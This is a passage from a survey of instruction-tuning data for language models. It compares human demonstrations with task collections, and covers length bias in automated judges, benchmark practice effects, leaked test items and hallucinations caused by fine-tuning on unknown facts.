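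Dubois and colleagues didn't rescore the models from *How Far Can Camels Go?*, and their results aren't directly comparable with that paper's because they compared models with GPT-4 Turbo, which is much stronger than Davinci-003. Their leaderboard does include a 12-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAssistant, though it has a different base model from those in the paper. Its answers were about a third as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, so the bias toward longer answers had lowered its score, and correcting for length raised its win rate from 1.8% to 3.3%.

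The correction might raise Flan V2's score from 3.2% to about 8% and lower OpenAssistant's from 58.1% to about 45%. These rough estimates use the largest corrections in each direction that Dubois and colleagues report, excluding a deliberate attempt to fool the formula. The upward one multiplies a model's odds of winning by about 2.7, and the downward one multiplies them by about 0.6. The true corrections could be larger, since Flan V2's answers may be unusually short. But its odds would have to rise thirtyfold for it to draw level with Davinci-003, and a bias in favour of long answers probably isn't strong enough to account for so large a gap.

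The formula can also overrate short answers. To try to game it, the researchers cut GPT-4's weaker answers to a few characters and left the good ones unchanged. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a first version of the formula estimated 25.9% because it attributed the losses to length. An added safeguard lowered the estimate to 12.2%, still about three times the uncorrected rate. A model trained on Flan V2 could be overrated in the same way if its answers are both short and bad.

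A more basic objection to treating length as a bias is that an answer can be worse because it is short. Someone who asks for a story about a bear at the beach and gets one sentence has reason to be disappointed, and scoring the story as if it were full length ignores a real fault. But three extra paragraphs add nothing to an answer about the capital of California. A single correction for all requests can't distinguish between these cases. People are also drawn to longer answers, and AlpacaEval originally didn't control for length because its developers had found similar biases in human judges.

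The choice of GPT-4 as judge is less of a worry. Dubois and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large judge five models that GPT-4 Turbo had also judged. The scores differed, but all three judges ranked the models in the same order.

### What people thought of the answers

Wang and colleagues also recruited 18 researchers and students to judge answers to 332 requests. These raters compared the 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human and GPT mixture with three others: ChatGPT, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same mixture, and a 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture. They did not rate any model trained only on Flan V2, Dolly or OpenAssistant, so the figures of 3.2%, 13.7% and 58.1% are based entirely on GPT-4's judgement. People did judge the answers in OpenAI's comparison, which found a smaller gap between demonstrations and benchmarks.

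The raters mostly agreed with GPT-4. They preferred ChatGPT to the large model trained on the human and GPT mixture, and preferred that model to the other two. Adding model-written answers to the human mixture gave what the researchers call "a large performance boost". When two raters judged the same pair of answers, their agreement score was 0.72, counting half a point if only one of them called it a tie.

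The raters also answered a simpler question, whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it did what the request asked, had no significant errors and didn't repeat itself. Agreement on this question was higher, at 0.84. GPT-4 had given the small model trained on GPT-written data a higher win rate than the large model trained on the human mixture (48.6% against 43.4%), but people found the large model's answers acceptable more often. Four-fifths of the large model's training records were converted benchmark items, so it may have written plainer answers than the small model while making fewer serious mistakes.

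## Which kind raises scores on benchmark tasks?

The FLAN team wanted a model that could do types of benchmark task it had never trained on, and task collections worked well for this from the start. Wei and colleagues gave FLAN an instruction but no solved examples, using the template that did best on spare labelled items. FLAN beat GPT-3, a somewhat larger model, on 20 of 25 datasets. On ten of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given solved examples.

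FLAN's own base model is a better comparison than another company's model, and fine-tuning improved on its scores for most datasets. Fine-tuning didn't help much when the task was to finish a sentence, because a base model can already do that. On seven such tests, covering common sense and pronoun resolution, FLAN beat its base model on only three.

### Tk-Instruct against InstructGPT

In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with Tk-Instruct, which they made by fine-tuning Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 on the 757 English training tasks in the Super-NaturalInstructions collection. InstructGPT has 16 times as many parameters. They tested both models on 119 English tasks of types absent from Tk-Instruct's training. They also tested a multilingual version, mTk-Instruct, on 35 tasks in other languages. Each prompt contained the task's definition and two solved examples.

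The score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference answer, in the same order. It is lower if the sequence covers little of the reference or if the answer contains many other words. A perfect match scores 100.

| Method | English tasks | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer from a solved example | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5 without instruction training (11B) | 30.2 | not tested |
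| T0 (11B) | 32.3 | not tested |
| GPT-3 (175B) | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT (175B) | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| mTk-Instruct (13B) | 57.1 | 66.1 |
| Tk-Instruct (11B) | 62.0 | not tested |
| Model trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 | 94.0 |

Tk-Instruct outscored InstructGPT by 9.9 points in English, and mTk-Instruct outscored it by 13.3 points in the other languages. InstructGPT's score in the other languages is hardly evidence of skill, since it is only 2.5 points higher than the score of a program that copies an answer from the request.

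OpenAI's contractors had preferred InstructGPT's responses to customers' requests over those of models trained on FLAN and T0 in nearly four out of five comparisons. The two results are compatible because the tests share few tasks. Customers mostly wanted new text, ideas and conversation, while Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks tend to require short answers.

The two tests also favor different answers. If the reference answer to the violin question is "yes", then "Yes, because playing the violin is a way of making music" scores about 17 on ROUGE-L, because one of its eleven words matches. A customer might prefer the longer answer. This difference could have lowered InstructGPT's score, but probably not by much, because it had two solved examples to imitate. Crowd workers also compared several models' answers with the reference answers, and their judgments had a correlation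 of 0.998 with ROUGE-L scores.

Training on the test's format probably mattered more. T0 was also trained on a task collection, yet it scored barely above T5, which had no instruction training, and 20 points below InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues suspect that the instructions in T0's training data were too different in style from theirs. Tk-Instruct, by contrast, was trained on hundreds of tasks laid out exactly like those in the test.

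Experiments with a three-billion-parameter version show how much the layout can matter. When the request contained only a definition, a model trained on definitions alone scored 45.0, and one trained on solved examples alone scored 22.4. Training on definitions and examples together made the model much less sensitive to the layout. The English result therefore shows that a task collection can beat demonstrations and reinforcement learning on tasks in its own style, even with a much smaller model, but not that every task collection would.

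### What counts as held out?

A model can be tested on something new in three senses. Suppose that its training included the benchmark with the violin item:

- **A new example** is another pair of sentences from the same benchmark.
- **A new dataset** is a different benchmark that also asks whether one sentence follows from another.
- **A new task type** is one with no counterpart in training, so this model would need to be tested on something other than inference.

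A high score on new examples shows only that the model learned the benchmark. Testing on a new task type is the hardest of the three tests and the closest to following an unfamiliar instruction. But drawing the boundaries between types takes judgement. For example, when Wei and colleagues tested inference, they also removed paraphrase tasks from training, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to judging whether one follows from the other.

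In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) built a collection for all three tests by merging eight existing collections into 1,991 tasks. They used 1,545 of these tasks to fine-tune the 30- and 175-billion-parameter versions of OPT, Meta's open base model.

Merging collections makes it easy to train on a test task by accident, because the same benchmark can appear in several of them under different instructions. In one benchmark item, the task is to choose the more plausible effect of setting off a bomb. The answer is "1" in Super-NaturalInstructions and "The bomb exploded." in FLAN and two other collections. A program that compared only the instructions and answers could miss that these are the same item.

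Iyer and colleagues therefore searched for any run of 13 words or word pieces that appeared in both a training task and a test task. They manually examined about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which more than 1% of the test items overlapped with training, and removed one task from a pair if training on it would give an unfair advantage. They kept pairs that shared only background material, such as Wikipedia text, and had unrelated answers.

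The fine-tuned models outperformed OPT at both sizes on all four test collections. They still did worse on MMLU and BBH than Google's fine-tuned PaLM and T5 models, which were trained on a collection of similar size. Training on a similar number of tasks evidently doesn't make up for other differences between models.

### More tasks or more examples?

Wei and colleagues held out three task clusters and trained on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each added cluster except sentiment analysis, which made almost no difference. The score hadn't levelled off at seven clusters.

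Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with far more tasks. Scores rose by about the same amount each time the number of training tasks doubled, up to 757 tasks. Their three-billion-parameter model scored 48.4 with 128 tasks and about 54 with 757, or roughly 2.3 points per doubling. If the 11-billion-parameter model improved at the same rate, it would need around 30,000 tasks to match a model trained on the test tasks themselves. This estimate extrapolates far beyond 757 tasks, but it gives an idea of how slowly scores rise as tasks are added.

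Scores levelled off at 64 examples per task. That is about 48,000 records for the 757 tasks, or roughly 2% of what those tasks would contain at the collection's average size. A task collection's millions of records are therefore much less useful than their number suggests. Someone adding to a collection should gain more from an hour spent on a new kind of task than from thousands of extra examples of an old one.

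Findings on small models are less consistent. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benchmarks lowered scores on held-out tasks for models of eight billion parameters or fewer, perhaps because learning about 40 tasks used up all their capacity. But Wang and colleagues' three-billion-parameter model, trained on many more tasks, easily outscored an 11-billion-parameter T5 that had no instruction training. The two projects also used different base models and tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

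### A thousand fine-tuned models

FLAN data did much worse in a later, much larger set of experiments. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) tried to fine-tune 1,070 models and succeeded with all but 11. They started from twelve base models of seven to nine billion parameters, four built mainly for English, four for Chinese and four for Japanese. The ten training datasets were all in English. In the main runs, they used 1,000 random examples from each dataset so that none had an advantage in size.

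Three of the datasets were subsets of FLAN, covering knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. LIMA, the closest to human demonstrations, has about 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Roughly three-quarters come from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the LIMA team wrote the rest. The other datasets covered general requests, coding and mathematics, mostly with model-written answers.

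Harada and colleagues report results mainly for ten of the base models, on twelve benchmarks. Ten of the benchmarks test mathematics, coding, knowledge and exam questions, and the other two consist of open-ended requests graded by a model. On average, training on the FLAN subsets lowered most scores. The researchers name one exception where scores rose, Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people had typed into a search engine. Its training items are part of the FLAN knowledge subset, so the gain is on new examples of a familiar task, the easiest of the three tests above.

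LIMA didn't do well either, giving no substantial gains compared with Alpaca and UltraChat, two general sets of model-written answers that improved scores fairly consistently. Length can't explain the gap between LIMA and UltraChat, because records in both average just under 400 words.

The result for FLAN is a poor guide to task collections in general. Each subset draws on only two to five benchmarks, while the earlier experiments suggest that much of a task collection's value comes from having many kinds of task. The knowledge records average only 22 words and the reasoning records only 42. Harada and colleagues also used a version of FLAN without the lists of permitted answers that Wei and colleagues had added to classification requests, and they tested only models near the size at which Wei and colleagues had seen harm. By contrast, *How Far Can Camels Go?* found that the much broader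 Flan V2 mixture raised the MMLU score of a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

The base models were also newer. Some developers now include instructions and answers in pretraining data, so these models may have gained less from a small sample of FLAN than GPT-3 would have.

### Predictable text helped most

Harada and colleagues also looked for a property of the data that would predict which datasets raise scores. The best was perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the base model. With $L$ as the loss on a text of $T$ tokens,

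$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(\frac{L}{T}\right).$$

For many of the models and benchmarks, a base model's scores tended to rise more after training on a dataset with lower perplexity for that model. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the dataset's tokens higher probabilities. It is 10 if every token gets a probability of one tenth, and 2 if every token gets one half.

Other properties predicted the gains less well. The average length of a record correlated only modestly with them. Similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark had a correlation of 0.11, which could easily be due to chance, although mathematics data did help with mathematics and code with coding. Training on 20,000 examples instead of 1,000 gave no consistent advantage.

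The most useful text is the text a model already finds easy, even though such text should contain little for it to learn. Harada and colleagues suggest that predictable data helps because it requires little new learning or unlearning. A thousand examples are unlikely to teach a model much mathematics or history, but they can change how it answers. Predictable examples may do this while disturbing less of what the model already knows.

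The correlation can't show that predictability is the cause, because there are only ten datasets and they differ in many ways at once. For example, a trivia answer with no explanation may be hard to predict, but it is also short and in an unusual format for a chat model. Harada and colleagues add that perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens and on its initial training data, and that larger models might behave differently.

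### Practice for the test

Benchmark scores can also rise because a model was trained on the kind of question the test uses. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". They don't consider it cheating, and compare it with training at altitude for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers allowed and which helped some runners.

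They tested 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark. They split the models into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe adding instruction data to a base model's training text or choosing that text by its effect on benchmark scores. To compare models that had used different amounts of computing, they fitted the formula

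$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon.$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C is the amount of compute used to train it, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy stays flat until compute reaches the threshold $c_e$, then rises at the rate $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average advantage in accuracy for the same amount of compute. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is random variation.

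The newer models' advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the advantage disappeared.

They also produced a similar gap by fine-tuning copies of the older models on the same data, then removed it by fine-tuning both groups. The table gives the estimated differences in percentage points.

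| Comparison | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models against older ones | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| After equal practice for both | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice against older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| After equal further practice for both | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Task collections train models for benchmarks almost by design. Flan V2 raised LLaMA's MMLU score by 8.3 points, close to the 8.6 points that older models gained on MMLU after training on other multiple-choice benchmarks. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that training on the format could account for much of Flan V2's gain. OpenAssistant's demonstrations raised the same LLaMA model's score by only one point, perhaps only because they contain few multiple-choice questions. A fairer test of which dataset taught the model more would fine-tune both versions of the model on the same multiple-choice questions before comparing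 their scores.

Practice effects still matter when a model will be used for tasks that resemble benchmarks. If a company needs one-word labels for a million reviews, a model that reliably produces them is more useful, even if it has no more knowledge than another model. The correction estimates how good a model could become after further training, while an ordinary test score measures how well it performs now.

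### Leaked test items

A leaked test item is a test question that ends up in the training data, often because someone posted it on the web. A model can then memorise the answer, which raises its score only on that item. Training on similar questions helps the model answer new ones, at least those in the same format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that practice explains the gap they found better than leaks do. They tested models on ARC, which consists of science questions, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Testers usually run these benchmarks without showing the model the answer options, and check which option it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. In this form, newer models had no clear advantage on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag.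 Switching MMLU to the form without listed options cut their lead there from about 7 points to less than one.

Fine-tuning the older models on questions from other benchmarks closed the gap, which would be hard to explain if the newer models led because they had memorised the test questions. Memorisation should also have helped the newer models in both formats, though they might conceivably remember a leaked question only in the format in which they saw it.

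Developers can search training data for leaked test items, but such a search doesn't rule out practice on the same kinds of problems. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including GSM8K, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. A new mathematics problem of the same kind as those in GSM8K would correctly pass this check.

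Developers sometimes deliberately give models practice for benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that compares benchmark questions and answers with candidate documents for a base model's training text, so that developers can favour the documents that match. A benchmark can influence a model in this way even if no test items leak into the training text.

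### Later tests of the correction

Benchmark rankings also agree more when every model is fine-tuned on a benchmark's training items before being tested on it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) fine-tuned 61 models separately on the training items of each of 24 benchmarks. They measured agreement between two benchmarks' rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Fine-tuning raised the average tau from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then put a typical pair of models in the same order about 88% of the time, up from 76%.

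The largest models in the study had only 14 billion parameters, and nearly all the benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or a similar format. The agreement is about benchmark scores after training and may not extend to writing stories or giving advice.

The choice of practice material can also distort the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

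Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one item with a reference answer. They first use reinforcement learning on that item to teach the model the format. The model then answers each test question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the majority. It therefore trains on the actual test questions, but without their reference answers. To check whether the model was only adapting to those questions, Wang and Heckel trained it on half of MATH-500 and tested it on the other half, where scores were almost the same.

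They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model, but after equal practice the gap almost disappeared. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's answers, kept a consistent advantage.

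## Why do the two kinds of data lead to different behaviour?

Readers tend to like the answers of models trained on long human demonstrations, while models trained on task collections tend to do better on benchmarks. Both kinds of model are trained with the same loss, so the difference must come from the training examples. Fine-tuning might teach a model to copy the form of its training answers, to produce only the outputs that a benchmark accepts, or to state facts it never learned. The human wording might also be hard to learn from. All of these could happen at once, though most experiments test only one at a time.

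### Copying the form of the answers

The simplest explanation is that a model trained on one-word answers gives one-word answers, whatever it knows. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took this idea furthest in *LIMA*. Their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and skill from its original training text, and that fine-tuning only teaches it which style of text to use with a user. If they are right, a small number of examples should be enough to teach that style.

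LIMA tested this by fine-tuning the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on 1,000 examples. Of these, 750 came from the web: 400 answers from the Stack Exchange forums, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 stories and poems from a writing forum on Reddit. The researchers wrote another 200 and lightly edited 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. So most of the examples are human writing that nobody produced as a demonstration, and 5% are converted benchmark items.

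The team wanted varied requests but answers in a uniform style. From Stack Exchange, it kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters and dropped any written in the first person. Many of the answers the team wrote itself begin by acknowledging the question.

Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 requests with those of other models.

| Rival | LIMA's answer was as good or better |
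|---|---|
| Davinci-003 | 65% |
| Bard | 58% |
| Claude | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 43% |

These figures include ties, so the workers preferred GPT-4's answer outright 57% of the time. The rivals also had different base models, which makes it hard to attribute LIMA's wins to its data. The workers also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written records, which is a cleaner comparison because the base model is the same.

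The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated 50% excellent and found that 12% failed to meet the request's requirements. For 43 of the 50 requests, the training data had an example in a related format. On 20 requests without such an example, 45% of the answers were excellent and 20% failed.

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from very small additions to the data. LIMA's original training set had no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test chats. After the team added 30 conversations and retrained the model, it failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Six examples with required layouts, such as a product page with set headings, were enough for it to write a marketing plan with the sections a user had asked for, although the data contained no marketing plans. A model with no existing ability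 to hold a conversation probably could not learn to do so from 30 examples.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA on different sets of forum answers and had ChatGPT grade the results for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering the Stack Exchange answers for quality and style raised the grade by half a point. Varied Stack Exchange questions worked better than those from wikiHow, which all ask how to do something. Increasing the number of examples up to 16-fold made no difference.

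These results are weaker evidence of quality than they appear, because the filter removed short answers and the grader was instructed to give the top mark only to text organised with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A model could have gained half a point by adopting that layout.

### Does fine-tuning teach only style?

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment with tests that have right answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and other copies on 1,000 training items from a benchmark, either GSM8K (school mathematics) or SubQA (multi-step questions). GPT-4o then judged which model's answers were better, using the LIMA team's instructions for judges.

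| | LIMA examples | Benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, correct | 14.7% | 46.5% |
| Mathematics, preferred by GPT-4o | 84.4% | 0.24% |
| Multi-step questions, correct | 21% | 36% |
| Multi-step questions, preferred by GPT-4o | 20% | 57% |

The mathematics results show the same split between preference and accuracy, with one base model and equal numbers of examples. The judge, GPT-4o, preferred the LIMA model's answers on all but 15.6% of the questions. The benchmark-trained model was right and the LIMA model wrong on at least 31.8%, so GPT-4o must have chosen a wrong answer over a correct one on at least 16%. On the multi-step questions, though, preference and accuracy favoured the same model.

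Raghavendra and colleagues also had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers by type of error. Mistakes in format levelled off after about 100 training examples, as the style hypothesis would predict, but mistakes in reasoning kept falling as the number of examples grew. Across several tasks and model families, accuracy $P$ followed a power law in the number of examples $D$:

$$P \propto D^{1/b}.$$

Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. Zhou and colleagues saw no such gain from more data, probably because they graded helpfulness, which a model can improve just by presenting its answers better.

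The benchmark-trained models had practised the kind of question used in the test, and the previous section showed how much that can raise scores. But practice that keeps reducing reasoning errors after the model gets the format right must be teaching more than format. The model may still be learning to use a skill from its original training, which would be consistent with a weaker version of the hypothesis. The strong version, in which fine-tuning changes only presentation, fits the data poorly. In undated course slides, Lambert also objects to calling training on human feedback "just style transfer", a label he says it had acquired by about 2023.

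### Choosing the longest answers

If form matters so much, choosing records by a crude rule such as length might work as well as choosing them carefully by hand. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 1,000 Alpaca records with the longest answers. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers in 46.3% of comparisons with a LIMA-trained model, and the LIMA-trained model's answers in 28.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had graded most of these long Alpaca records 3.5 out of 5 for quality, well below the records that a quality filter would choose.

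Model judges' preference for long answers probably doesn't explain the result. LIMA's training answers are more than twice as long as the selected Alpaca answers, and the models tuned on the two sets wrote answers of similar length. Zhao and colleagues also prevented models trained on ordinary Alpaca data from ending an answer before 150 tokens, which made their answers about as long as those of the model trained on the longest records. The judges still preferred the model trained on the longest records. In a separate study, people told to ignore length preferred it to the model trained on all of Alpaca 71% of the time.

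Training on long answers therefore seems to change more than the length of the output. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a long answer forces the model to stay on topic and is harder to memorise. But length alone isn't enough. A 13-billion-parameter base model did better when trained on LIMA than on the longest Alpaca records. After GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote those records for style, structure and detail, the win rate of the seven-billion-parameter model trained on them rose from 3.2% to 6.0% on the newer version of AlpacaEval, even though its answers became slightly shorter.

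### Learning which outputs are allowed

Task collections also teach a form of answer, but a much narrower one. A sentiment benchmark accepts only "positive" or "negative", so a model can score much better simply by learning to answer with one of those words.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, tested how much the benefit of instruction tuning depends on the content of the instructions. They fine-tuned a T5 model with 770 million parameters on Super-NaturalInstructions, replacing the definition of each classification task with a list of the permitted labels and removing the definitions of all other tasks. On task types absent from training, models trained and tested this way scored almost as well as models given the full definitions.

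A second experiment kept the definitions but replaced the solved example in each training request with one whose answer was correctly formatted but wrong. This made almost no difference with 50 or fewer training items per task, but with 200, the correct examples worked slightly better.

A comparison with guessing shows where the early gains come from:

| Method | Gives a permitted label | Gives the right label |
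|---|---|---|
| T5 before fine-tuning | 27% | 12.8% |
| T5 after one training item per task | 97% | 43% |
| Random choice among permitted labels | 100% | 42.6% |

After training on one item per task, the model had learned to answer with a label, but it was no better than chance at choosing the right one. With 200 items per task it reached 52%, so the additional data taught it something beyond the format.

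This also helps explain T0's poor results against Tk-Instruct. On the classification tasks, T0 gave a permitted label only 65% of the time and the right one 34% of the time. When Kung and Peng restricted its output to permitted labels, it got 51% right, ahead of a small Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction (47%). T0's choices had been reasonably good, but its answers often didn't use the permitted wording. On tasks that require generated text, it remained far behind Tk-Instruct.

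The stronger claim that these models ignore instructions faces a serious objection, because neither experiment removed both the definition and the correct examples at once. The requests with emptied definitions still had two solved examples, from which a model could work out the task, and the requests with misleading examples still had the definition. In the FLAN tests, where the instruction was the only guide, models trained without instructions did much worse. FLAN was also far larger than any model that Kung and Peng trained.

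They later ran a similar test on Alpaca, a model trained on a wide variety of requests. Removing the task definitions at test time, without retraining the model, lowered its score by 9.6 points on tasks that require generated text and by 3.4 points on classification. Training on varied requests may make a model rely more on what the request says. None of their experiments used human demonstrations, but learning to rely on a list of permitted answers would be of little use there, since a request for a story about a bear has no such list.

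### Facts that the model doesn't know

A correct, complete and well-written training answer can still teach a model to answer questions when it doesn't know the answer. John Schulman, whom Berkeley News' *ChatGPT developer John Schulman on making AI more truthful* describes as the lead developer of ChatGPT, explained this in a public lecture in April 2023. According to The Decoder, one example was a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo. If the fine-tuning data includes the answer, "Solo", but the model never learned it from its original training text, the model picks up this habit. Incorrect training answers can have the opposite effect and lead a model to withhold information it has.

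The loss on a single example shows why. Suppose a request asks when a little-known railway station opened. The contractor looks it up and writes "1932". The model has no information about the station. It assigns a probability of 0.5 to starting with "I'm not sure" and spreads the other 0.5 evenly over 100 possible years, so "1932" gets 0.005. If the year is a single token, the loss on it is about 5.3.

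Training can lower this loss by teaching the model that this station opened in 1932, which helps with one record. It can also teach the model to always name a year instead of expressing doubt, which doubles the probability of "1932" to 0.01 and lowers the loss to 4.6. The second change lowers the loss on every record where somebody looked up an unfamiliar date, so it is the one likely to carry over to new questions. Asked about another station, the model will name a year and be wrong 99 times out of 100, and its answer won't show the user the uncertainty that its probabilities still reflect.

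A contractor who researches diligently can therefore do harm, and can't easily avoid it, because people don't know which facts the model has learned. Goldberg (2023) argued in the same month that one consideration makes reinforcement learning necessary for models like ChatGPT, in addition to learning from demonstrations. Leo Gao had raised a version of the worry about invented facts in a 2021 post.

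### Testing the effect of unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument with PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, and short factual questions generated from an online database. They asked the model each question 170 times, varying the solved examples in the prompt and sampling several answers, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

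The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on spare questions peaked, after five to ten passes, the model had learned few of them and they did little harm. Removing them from the data hardly changed the result. After 50 passes, the model had learned them all and did worse on new questions. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect with a fitted equation:

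$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u.$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each as a fraction of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all the known examples adds about 3.7 points, and then learning all the unknown ones takes away about 4.2.

The most worrying result is that training on unknown facts can make a model worse at questions the base model reliably got right. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of these questions correctly at the early stopping point but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Long training alone can't explain the drop, because a model trained for just as long on well-known facts still scored 98.4%. Accuracy also fell on kinds of questions absent from training, though by less.

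Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" reduced wrong answers, but it also reduced right ones. When half of the training set consisted of unknown questions, the ordinary model answered every test question and got 43% right at the early stopping point. The model trained on the "I don't know" answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, while right answers fell from 43% to 36%.

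Benchmarks carry the same risk as demonstrations. In the published benchmark that Gekhman and colleagues used, 36% of the facts were unknown to the model. For example, the listed answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is "Hubbard County", while the model's guesses included Louisiana and Texas. FLAN's closed-book question answering has the same format. Inference and sentiment items don't have this problem, since their answers are judgements about text in the request. Summarisation shouldn't either, but an XSum reference summary that includes a name missing from the article may well encourage the same habit.

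Demonstration sets may carry a higher risk in one respect, because developers repeat them more often. OpenAI made 16 passes through its demonstrations, but less than one pass through the FLAN data when it trained a version of GPT-3 on it. However, passes aren't directly comparable between studies with different training settings. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model and short answers. Measuring the unknown facts in a long demonstration would need a different method, which they leave to future work. They report that Llama 3's developers nevertheless adopted the principle and tried to keep fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had already learned.

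### What makes unknown facts harmful?

A later study suggests that the mix of facts matters as well as their number. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, invented people with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They trained a small base model (Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters) on text about some of these people, to control which of these facts it had learned. They then fine-tuned it on questions about all four attributes.

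When every training question about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people the model knew. Accuracy on real-world questions fell too. A small number of unknown facts did much more damage when the training set had no known facts of the same type. If some known facts remained, accuracy declined slowly until most facts of that type were unknown. A task collection that includes a whole benchmark of obscure facts could therefore do more harm than the same facts scattered among familiar ones.

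Dang and colleagues also found a possible mechanism. After training on unknown facts, the model gave less weight to the person's name when answering and relied more on the surrounding words. The effect spread most easily to questions with similar wording, even if their meaning differed. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored the weight on the name and repaired much of the damage. The researchers also ran key experiments on larger models, including one with 32 billion parameters, to check whether the findings generalise.

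Fine-tuning can still add knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues tested this with 100 news events from after Llama 3's training data ended. A model already fine-tuned on multi-step questions learned the events and used them in further reasoning better than the base model did. They measured whether a model learned the new facts, not what happened to the old ones, which Gekhman and colleagues measured.

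### Wording that is unfamiliar to the model

Both kinds of data contain human wording, which may be harder for a model to learn from than text closer to its own. For each answer token, training pushes up the model's score for that token in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave it. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets about ten times the push of one with a probability of 0.9. If a person solves a mathematics problem in unusual phrases, much of the training goes into reproducing those phrases, and these changes may disturb the model's other abilities.

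Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, compared training on human solutions to benchmark problems with training on solutions written by GPT-4 or Claude 3.5. They fine-tuned two small chat models, Mistral and Llama 2, on up to 1,000 examples at a time. Mistral solved 43.4% of GSM8K problems after training on human solutions and 59.7% after training on GPT-4's. For algebra, the figures were 20.6% and 30.2%. Llama 2 gained less.

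Training on the human solutions also did more damage to other skills. Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K problems before this training. Training on human algebra solutions lowered that to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's solutions to the same problems raised it to 55.3%.

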